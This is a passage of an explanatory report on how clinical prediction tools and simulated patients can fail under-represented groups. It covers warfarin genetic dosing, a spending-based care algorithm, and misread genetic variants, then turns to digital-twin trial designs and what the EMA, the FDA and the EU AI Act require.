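When their doses came from the genetic formula, Black patients spent about two fewer days of the period in the target range, took longer to reach it, and were more likely to have an INR above it. The overall result does not show this because the loss for Black patients and the apparent gain for everyone else almost cancel out.

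Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the races could be due to chance. But they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference, since genetic formulas were already known to predict Black patients' doses less well. The trial found no overall difference in bleeding or clots, although it was too small to rule one out. Earlier trials could not have detected the problem because they enrolled almost no Black patients.

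The most likely explanation is that the formula used the wrong variants for these patients. The CYP2C9 gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and people with certain variants need lower doses. COAG tested for two of them, *2 and *3, along with a variant in another gene. *Poor warfarin dose prediction with pharmacogenetic algorithms* (Drozda, Wong and colleagues, 2015) examined four other CYP2C9 variants (*5, *6, *8 and *11) and a further genetic marker that matter for African Americans. If a patient has *8 but neither *2 nor *3, the formula treats their enzyme as normal and predicts too high a dose. This is concept shift, because two patients with the same inputs need different doses.

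Among 274 African Americans taking warfarin, one dosing formula overestimated the dose for carriers of a CYP2C9 variant by a median of 2.2 mg a day, a large error for a drug that doctors often start at 5 mg a day. Adjusting the formula for the missing variants made its predictions more accurate, but Drozda and colleagues did not test whether patients then spent more time in the target range.

The data used to develop these formulas help explain the omission. *Warfarin dosing algorithms*, a review of 433 formulas, found that only 28% of the datasets had at least 5% Black participants, and the median Black share in those was 14%. Asian patients were much better represented. About half of the formulas came from data that included Asian participants, and in the typical such dataset everyone was Asian.

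Differences in patient mix may also help explain why trials of gene-guided dosing disagreed. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that in the later GIFT trial, gene-guided dosing increased time in range by 3.4 points among 1,588 patients, of whom 6% were Black. Under the transport formula, averaging COAG's results for non-Black and Black patients over GIFT's patient mix gives 0.94 × 2.8 − 0.06 × 8.3, or a gain of 2.1 points. Racial mix could therefore account for more than half of the gap between the trials, though the wide intervals make this a rough estimate.

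The trials also differed in design. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* notes that GIFT used genetic dosing for 11 days instead of five and tested an additional gene. A European trial, EU-PACT, compared genetic dosing with fixed doses, which are easier to outperform than a dosing formula. *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress* reports that EU-PACT patients spent 67.4% of the time in the therapeutic range with genetic dosing and 60.3% without. A hospital that relied on EU-PACT alone would have had good reason to adopt the approach. But because 98% of the patients were white, the results would not have shown that genetic dosing might make care worse for Black patients.

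### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Black patients were present in the data in the best-known study of bias in medical prediction. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as appointments with dedicated nurses. The study used the tool's scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

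At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The tool did not take race as an input.

The cause was the developers' choice to predict future health spending as a proxy for future need. Average spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, distance, lack of trust and doctors' behaviour may all contribute to this gap. The tool predicted spending well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The tool would therefore have passed an audit that compared predicted with actual spending by race.

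Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same inputs to predict different outcomes. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
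| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3%, to 26.7%, and this group still accounted for much of the spending. The study's most quoted figure is its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team calculated this by replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients according to their actual illnesses. Nobody could have known those illnesses in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a redesigned tool could achieve.

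Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a combined measure of health and spending, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

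Generative event models could have the same fault, since many of the recorded events they predict are instances of patients receiving care. Recruiting more people from a district where few patients see specialists would only make the model better at predicting how little care people there get.

### Misread genetic variants

A group can also be missing from the reference data that researchers use for comparison. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) gives the example of genetic tests for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a sometimes fatal thickening of the heart muscle. Because those data included too few people of African ancestry, researchers classified harmless variants as causes of the disease.

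A variant looks suspicious if patients have it and healthy people don't. Two of the variants entered the medical literature after researchers had compared patients with only 85 and 100 healthy people, none of them identified as having African ancestry. Between 2005 and 2007, a leading American laboratory told seven patients that one of these variants was harmful or presumed harmful. All seven were of African or unspecified ancestry. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

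Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on them. These two variants and three similar ones each occur in at least 2.9% of Black Americans, but only about 0.2% of people have the disease. Even if every Black American with the disease carried the same variant, at most 7% of its carriers would be ill. A comparison group of 100 Black Americans would have had a 95% chance of including at least one healthy carrier.

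An error like this affects whole families. Relatives with the harmless variant may give up sport and have years of heart checks, while relatives without it may stop having checks even though they could have inherited the real cause of the illness, which is still unknown.

### Whether to use a tool that works better for some groups

Suppose doctors currently identify half of the patients who will have a heart attack, in both group A and group B. With a new model, they would identify 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The model would create a 20-point gap, but withholding it would leave both groups worse off. This is a good argument for using the model while working to improve it for group B.

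The argument requires evidence that group B benefits, which an average can't provide. In COAG, the overall difference was close to zero, but Black patients did clearly worse. The argument also assumes that helping one patient leaves no one else worse off. This is usually true of a drug dose but not of a place in a programme with limited capacity, where a tool that finds more of group A's high-risk patients can displace equally ill patients from group B.

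A more cautious policy is to wait until researchers have tested the model in each group. Kulkarni and Visweswaran recommend something close to this for heart disease decision tools in rural clinics, with local validation before use and limits on unequal performance set in advance. To show that overall figures can mislead, they cite a study of 56 algorithms for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, in which accuracy differed by 39% between Black and Asian patients even though the algorithms had similar overall scores. Retraining one model to perform more equally across sex, race and age reduced its overall performance only modestly.

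Such tests are difficult because they require so many patients. Peters and colleagues estimate that measuring a drug's effect precisely in each sex may take a trial twice the usual size, and that even this would probably be too small to show whether the two effects differ. A trial that is half women and just large enough to detect a drug's overall effect would need to be four times as large to detect a difference of the same size between women and men. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the trial would need to be far larger still.

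A strict rule could therefore keep a useful model from small groups indefinitely. Their current care may be no better tested, since doctors often treat them based on trials that enrolled few people like them. A model that passes a test can also be unfair. The spending forecast was accurate for both races, and its bias became clear only when it was compared with patients' actual illnesses.

Hospitals could instead use a model only for the groups in which it has passed a test. The *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guideline for Pharmacogenetics-Guided Warfarin Dosing* (2017) already does something similar, making separate recommendations by continental ancestry. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose*, a study of Latino patients in the United States and Latin America, attributes the guideline's different approach for patients of African ancestry largely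 to the COAG trial.

That study also shows how such a restriction, meant to protect one group, can deny a benefit to other people who share the same racial label. A formula without genetic data performed poorly for Latino patients who identified as Black, and ignoring their genes might lead doctors to give them too much warfarin. The researchers suggest that these patients may have less African ancestry than the African Americans in COAG. The numbers were small, so this is a warning rather than a firm result.

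Restricting a model's use also means that no evidence accumulates on how well it works for the excluded group. A randomised trial in that group would provide this evidence while limiting how many people are exposed to possible harm. Peters and colleagues suggest that researchers consider stopping a trial early if one subgroup shows signs of harm. This is feasible for warfarin, because clinicians can tell from the INR within weeks whether a dose is right, but much harder for a model that forecasts disease over 20 years.

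### Race as an input

Both formulas in COAG took race into account, yet the one with genetic data did worse than the other for Black patients. The spending forecast left race out and was still biased. Including or excluding race does not by itself make a model fair, but the choice affects its predictions.

The warfarin formulas adjusted for race by changing every Black patient's dose by the same proportion, and they assumed that each genetic variant had the same effect in everyone. In a study of 1,357 patients, *Race influences warfarin dose changes associated with genetic factors*, Limdi, Brown and colleagues (2015) found that the *2 variant was associated with a dose 20.6% lower in European Americans but only 3.0% lower in African Americans. A formula that applied the European American figure to everyone would reduce a 5 mg dose to about 4 mg for an African American carrier, when about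 4.85 mg would be right. Limdi and colleagues recommend a separate formula for each race, which predicted doses better in both groups.

Separate formulas are each fitted to fewer patients, which is a bigger problem for the smaller group, and someone has to decide which formula applies to a patient of mixed ancestry. Testing directly for the relevant genetic variants avoids that decision. Drozda and colleagues' adjusted formula takes this approach, but it was possible only because researchers had already studied enough people of African ancestry to find the variants.

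Others object to using race as an input because differences in outcomes often reflect racism and underinvestment, and a model can treat those effects as part of the patient's biology. Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite recent publications from the US National Academy of Medicine that call for moving beyond rules of thumb based on race. However, removing race from the inputs may not remove its influence. Kulkarni and Visweswaran note that neural networks can detect a patient's race from a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

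Much of the disagreement is about whether the recorded outcomes are accurate. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical inputs apart from race, and their recorded diabetes rates are 20% in group A and 10% in group B. A model that includes race predicts 20% for group A and 10% for group B, while one that excludes it predicts 15% for everyone.

If the records are right, including race gives correct predictions for both groups. But if 20% of group B also develop diabetes and doctors miss half of those cases, the prediction of 10% for group B is further from the truth than the 15% predicted without race. The records look the same in both situations, so deciding whether to include race requires outside knowledge about how well doctors diagnose each group.

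Auditors need data on race to compare outcomes between groups, even if the model doesn't use that data. Adding ethnicity as an input may achieve little for a group as small as UK Biobank's 236 Bangladeshi participants.

### Simulating groups that trials neglect

Simulation could also help people whom trials leave out. Peters and colleagues cite an analysis in which nearly 40% of 283 randomised trials had unjustified exclusions related to pregnancy. They describe proposals for models of pregnancy, hormonal cycles and the female pelvic floor, which could offer new ways to test treatments for conditions that affect only or mainly women. But they argue that a model can only be as representative as its data, and that trials with enough participants from different backgrounds are still necessary.

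The amount of data needed would depend on what the simulation has to predict. Drug levels in the blood are among the easier things to predict. With regular dosing, the average level of many drugs settles at the dose per hour divided by the rate at which the body clears the drug. If pregnancy increases clearance by half, the level falls to two thirds of its usual value, and a pregnant woman needs one and a half times the usual dose to restore it.

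A small study could measure the drug's average clearance in pregnancy. If clearance varied between pregnant women by about 30% of its average, measurements from 25 women would estimate that average to within about 12%. The study would show which dose produces the usual drug level, but not whether that level works as well in pregnancy or is safe for the fetus.

The warfarin and heart examples also suggest that a modest amount of data can help when researchers know what to measure. Drozda and colleagues improved a dosing formula's predictions using data from 274 African American patients. In the heart example, including 100 Black Americans in a comparison group would probably have revealed that each variant had been misread.

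Estimating a treatment's effect takes much more data, on both treated and untreated members of the group. Health records can sometimes provide it. Peters and colleagues cite a Danish study that used national registers to imitate a trial of diclofenac, a common painkiller, and found more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events among women who started it than among men who did. But without a comparison with untreated women and men, a difference like that could come from the patients' existing risks rather than the drug.

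This approach can't assess a drug that nobody has taken yet, and it depends on good records. Only 6% of published studies that imitate trials in this way come from low- and middle-income countries. For a new drug, a simulation would have to use the effect estimated in other patients, as Shook-Sa and colleagues did for breast cancer. That may be better than giving doctors no estimate, as long as they know it comes from other patients.

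Collecting the data also requires cooperation from people who may have reason to refuse. Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite a survey of patients from racial and ethnic minorities, 64% of whom were comfortable with their medical data being used to train AI. They link distrust to past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. They recommend involving communities from the start, as a heart health programme in Minnesota did when it designed its phone app with Black churches.

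More than 40% of patients face at least one barrier to digital care, such as poor broadband or having no suitable device. A digital twin that relies on smartwatch readings could correct a poor first prediction only for patients who own a smartwatch.

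## How trial designs and regulators limit reliance on simulated patients

A drug company can run an ordinary randomised trial and use each participant's simulated outcome to make the comparison more precise, or it can give everyone the drug and use the same simulation in place of a control group. If the simulation is wrong about the kind of people in the trial, the error does little harm in a randomised trial, but without a control group it directly biases the estimate of the drug's effect.

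### Simulated outcomes in a randomised trial

Suppose a company is testing a drug for a disease that gradually disables people. On a scale of daily functioning, patients lose 10 points in a year without the drug and 7 points with it, so the true effect is 3 points. The company's simulation was trained on data from healthier people and predicts a loss of only 8 points without treatment.

In a randomised trial, statisticians run the simulation for every participant using data from before treatment starts. They then calculate

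adjusted effect = difference in average outcome − b × difference in average prediction

Both differences are between the treated and control groups, and b measures how strongly predictions and outcomes are related in the trial. Because chance decides who gets the drug, the average prediction is about 8 points in both groups, so the last term is close to zero and the 2-point error cancels out. Even if the simulation is much worse for one ethnic group, its members are spread across the treated and control groups, so in a large trial the estimated effect is still unbiased.

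This method, called prognostic adjustment, makes the drug's effect easier to detect because the predictions explain some of the variation between patients. The variance of the estimated effect falls by the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25% and a correlation of 0.2 by only 4%. The number of patients the trial needs falls by the same percentage. The same 2-point error for every patient doesn't reduce the benefit, because it doesn't change the correlation. Most of the benefit is lost, however, if the simulation doesn't identify which patients will decline fastest.

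The gains from digital twins in real trials can be modest. Yang and colleagues describe a reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which digital twins reduced the unexplained variance by 9% to 15%. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between predicted and observed outcomes would produce the same reduction.

An unfamiliar population can still leave a trial too small if the company enrols fewer patients because it expects the gain. Suppose that, without the gain, the trial needs 500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. The company expects a correlation of 0.5 and enrols 375. If the participants differ from the training cohort and the correlation is only 0.2, the trial needed 480 patients, and its chance of detecting the effect is about 70%. The company is then more likely to abandon a useful drug.

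A smaller trial also provides less information about small groups and rare side effects. If a trial shrinks from 500 participants to 375, a group that makes up 4% of participants falls from 20 people to 15. If the drug causes a side effect in one patient in 200, the chance of seeing at least one case among the treated half falls from 71% to 61%.

### Simulated control groups

In a single-arm trial, every participant takes the drug, and the simulation predicts what would have happened without it. In the example, participants lose 7 points and the simulation predicts a loss of 8, so the drug appears to save 1 point instead of 3. The table shows the result each design would give, ignoring chance.

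| Predicted loss without treatment | Effect found in a randomised trial | Effect found in a single-arm trial |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10 points (correct) | 3 points | 3 points |
| 12 points | 3 points | 5 points |

Predicting too much decline is the more dangerous error, because it can make a useless drug look effective. This could happen if the simulation was trained on data from ordinary patients, who tend to have more illnesses than trial participants. Suppose patients lose 10 points with or without the drug and the simulation predicts a loss of 12. If individual results vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimated benefit in a trial with 100 participants has a standard error of 0.8 points. About 70% of such trials would find a statistically significant benefit. With 400 participants, nearly all would, so a larger trial makes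 the mistake more likely.

In *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated controls are an important tool when a control group is impractical or a company needs to decide early whether to continue with a drug. All five authors work at Unlearn.AI, which sells digital twins to drug companies. They acknowledge that single-arm trials don't provide the gold-standard evidence that randomised trials do. A valid result requires overlap and exchangeability between the trial's participants and the historical patients, and they say exchangeability may be the strongest assumption.

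Their main safeguard is a "doubly robust" estimate, which corrects the simulation using its errors in historical patients who did not receive the drug:

effect = average of (actual − predicted loss) in trial patients − weighted average of (actual − predicted loss) in historical patients

The weights are largest for the historical patients who most resemble the trial's participants. In the example, trial participants lost 7 points instead of the predicted 8, a difference of −1. If similar historical patients lost 10 points instead of the predicted 8, their difference is +2. The method correctly estimates that the drug reduces the loss by 3 points (−1 − 2 = −3). With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the simulation or the model behind the weights is correct.

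The correction fails if the historical patients fared differently for reasons that nobody recorded. Perhaps they had better nursing care and really did lose only 8 points. The simulation then appears to match the historical data perfectly, so the correction is zero and the estimated benefit is still 1 point. If the trial includes people over 80 and the historical data do not, there are also no data for calculating a correction for that group.

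Even when the correction works, it reduces precision. In the earlier example of reweighting, 1,000 patients carried about as much information as 190. With that many historical patients, the standard error for a trial of 100 people would rise from 0.8 to about 1.0.

Bertolini and colleagues point out that developers can train a simulation on broader data than weighting methods can use, and can test its predictions on historical patients held back from training. But those patients come from the same sources as the training cohort, so the test may not detect poor predictions for the trial's population. When the historical data aren't comparable with the trial, for instance because they contain no placebo effect, the team suggests adding an explicit assumption about the size of that effect, but concedes that this makes the result depend more on the model. Anyone can check their formulas, but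 their employer's business is a reason for caution about their view of when the design is suitable.

Yang and colleagues, two of whom work for drug companies, are stricter. If a randomised trial is feasible and ethical, they would accept an analysis as primary evidence only if it still contains a randomised comparison and researchers fixed its key assumption in advance and can probe it. Prognostic adjustment can meet both conditions when the company plans it before the trial.

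Yang and colleagues rate AI-generated controls as exploratory in SORAML, a leukaemia trial, even though the hazard ratio with generated controls (0.66) was very close to the ratio with real ones (0.64). The agreement is encouraging, but researchers could check it only because SORAML had a real control group. For rare or severe diseases in which randomisation is impossible or unethical, Yang and colleagues would make an exception and accept a non-randomised comparison if doctors know the disease's usual course well and the drug's effect is too large for bias to explain.

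A hybrid design keeps some randomised controls and adds simulated or historical ones, which can make the estimate more precise. In DEVOTE, a diabetes trial, the 95% interval for the difference in major cardiovascular events ran from −1.89 to 0.48 percentage points with the trial data alone. Adding patients from insurance records nearly halved its width, to between −1.29 and −0.001, and made the result barely significant. Yang and colleagues class this analysis as exploratory too, partly because the researchers did it after the fact.

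The randomised controls in a hybrid design can also reveal errors in a simulation, but a small control group can easily miss them. With 50 real controls in the earlier example, the estimate of the simulation's average error would have a standard error of 1.1 points, and a test would detect a 2-point error only about 40% of the time.

### What European regulators accept

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted prognostic adjustment in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). The opinion covers randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, but does not cover replacing the control group. The EMA agreed that the method's protection against bias and false positives doesn't depend on how good the predictions are. It would accept a smaller trial in principle, if the company allows for uncertainty in the predictions and still enrols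 enough patients for the trial's other purposes.

The agency declined to approve a general procedure for building the prediction model. It calls the external validity of the historical data "of paramount importance" and wants companies to measure the correlation in data separate from the training data. It also explains how a new mix of patients can weaken the predictions. If decline speeds up with age, a straight line fitted to people in their sixties will be too flat for people in their eighties. An ordinary analysis would fit the line to the trial's participants, but a prognostic score uses weights fixed in advance.

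The EMA expects companies to assess differences between the training and trial populations, but its opinion sets no minimum accuracy and does not require the model's results by subgroup. The agency warns that the main analysis can't give an unbiased estimate of the drug's effect in a subgroup, so that estimate needs a separate analysis. The EMA's general rules for qualifying new methods also require external validity for the method's intended use as a whole.

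Some European regulators remain sceptical. Minutes of a May 2026 meeting from EFSPI (2026), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, record that the regulators' statisticians had seen few submissions with scores of this kind. They called the scores problematic because nobody can interpret them. They also doubted whether companies should use the scores to shrink trials, since a trial needs enough patients to study safety and subgroups. A score that strongly predicts outcomes might also indicate that the drug works differently in different groups, in which case they want companies to examine each group separately.

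The industry statisticians replied that a score used only to improve precision doesn't need to be interpretable. They also noted that companies can shrink a trial in other ways, such as narrowing the entry criteria. For patients whom trials tend to exclude, this second point is a strong argument for prognostic adjustment, because it can make a trial cheaper without excluding them.

The EU AI Act sets broader data rules for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. Developers must check the data for biases and gaps and consider the setting where doctors will use the system. The instructions must also state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. This comes closer to requiring evidence by subgroup than the EMA's opinion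 does, although "where appropriate" leaves developers some discretion.

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act, as passed in 2024, set them to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so it may never cover a simulation that only helps to analyse a drug trial.

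### What the FDA asks for

The main American document on AI in drug development is a draft, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for a particular use:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
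4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In the FDA's example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose. The model has a large influence and a wrong decision could be fatal, so the FDA would want stricter standards and more detail.

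By the same reasoning, a simulation that only adjusts a randomised comparison has little influence, while one that replaces the control group has more because it supplies half of the comparison. If a model isn't credible enough, one of the FDA's remedies is to add other kinds of evidence, which reduces the model's influence. A company could add a randomised control group, for example.

The FDA's draft recommendations call for training data with enough representative participants. They also call for test data that are relevant to the intended use and independent of the training data, such as data from a different trial or health system. In a footnote, the FDA warns that a model may perform differently in populations that are under-represented in its data. The draft lists performance measures to report with confidence intervals, but the list does not include results by subgroup, so a company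 could follow it and report only one overall average. The recommendations are not binding.

A simulation that guides treatment may instead count as a medical device. The FDA's draft guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued the same month, does recommend reporting performance by subgroup.

The drug guidance was still a draft in May 2026, and its progress since then has been uncertain. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, said it was unclear who was leading the FDA's AI work.

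Meanwhile, the US government has been trying to make trials faster. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) set out a programme in June, and in September the FDA began taking applications for a pilot meant to bring new drugs to their first human trials sooner. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reports that the health department started an effort later that month to cut the time and cost of trials. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) adds that the department is offering funding for new approaches and considering an end to the traditional trial phases.

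None of these measures is presented as a standard for testing simulations in particular groups. They could still increase the use of simulations, since faster trials are one of the main things simulation companies promise. The FDA has also proposed a pilot of AI in early-phase trials, and RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that commenters asked for clearer objectives and specific metrics. Accuracy in under-represented groups would be a sensible metric to include.

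Simulated controls may gain acceptance first in rare diseases, because there are so few patients to randomise. In October the FDA announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). In a separate consultation on the design of rare-disease trials, a few commenters asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials (RAPS, *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*).

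### Trial diversity rules

Trials that enrolled more kinds of patients would give simulations better data to learn from. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit a diversity action plan for most late-stage drug trials, with enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The requirement covers only trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance. The agency issued a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025, and restored it after a court order. It missed its June 2025 deadline for the final version, and no company has to submit a plan until that version is published.

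Even if it were in force, the law would set goals for who enrols but would not require evidence that a drug or a simulation works in each group. An older FDA regulation requires drug applications to present effectiveness data by sex, age and race. It applies to the drug's results, so a company could comply without testing its simulation in any of those groups.

In draft guidance from November, the FDA tells companies not to set upper age limits in early trials for solid tumours without good reason, according to The Priority Review's *Nearly 1 in 5 recruiting US trials for adults exclude people 80* (2026), a machine-written summary of official sources. The effect may be small, because 561 of 595 such trials already had no limit. Age limits are far more common in mental health and metabolic trials, which the guidance doesn't cover.

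### Documenting the training data

Developers often use data that someone else collected, and they may not know which groups are missing from it. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024 to address this. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for the people who create datasets. They should explain in plain language why and how they collected the data, who is included, and who is missing and why. They should also describe any known errors or biases and state how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, since a patient's own answer may differ from a receptionist's guess.

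The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data to build or test a model. These users should identify in advance the groups for which the model might work poorly, compare its performance across those groups, and report any group with too little data to assess performance. For Delphi-2M, this would mean reporting that UK Biobank has too little data to show how well the model works for Bangladeshi women, instead of including them in an average for all Asian participants.

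The recommendations are voluntary, and documenting gaps in the data doesn't add the missing patients. Documentation also helps only if the person making a decision sees it, and Delphi-2M's simulated futures come without this documentation.

### Current use by drug companies

Drug companies are still mostly experimenting with simulated patients. Movetheneedle.news' *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026) describes a project announced in October that starts with lung health. The two companies want to know whether forecasts of a patient's disease under standard care could improve trial designs and reduce the number of people in control groups. They will consider fully simulated and hybrid control groups but are still studying whether the idea is feasible.

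If the twins were trained mainly on trials like those of nerandomilast, Boehringer's recent lung drug, they would have almost no data on how Black patients fare without treatment. Using the forecasts to adjust a randomised comparison would limit the effect of this gap on the trial's result, but using them as the control group would not.

Other companies simulate a whole trial, including the drug's effect, before the real one finishes. Reuters' *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) reports that drugmakers use these simulations to choose which drugs to develop and to assess companies they might buy. A simulation can take a month or less, while human trials take years. A McKinsey partner told Reuters that drugmakers were tentatively starting to use the technology. Demand is also growing in China, but Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the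 Key* reports that wider use will depend on enough patient data and regulators' acceptance.

BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, gave Reuters its predictions for several trials in July, before the results were known. It was right about five of the first six, including the failure of a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. Predicting results in advance is a much better test than explaining them afterwards. But guessing by coin toss would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so the record is still too short to show much skill.

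Predicting whether a trial will succeed is also easier than predicting how each patient will respond, because errors for different patients can cancel out, as in HealthFormer's trial comparisons. BioinvestGPT simulates people who match the real trial's entry criteria, so the virtual trial also leaves out anyone those criteria exclude.
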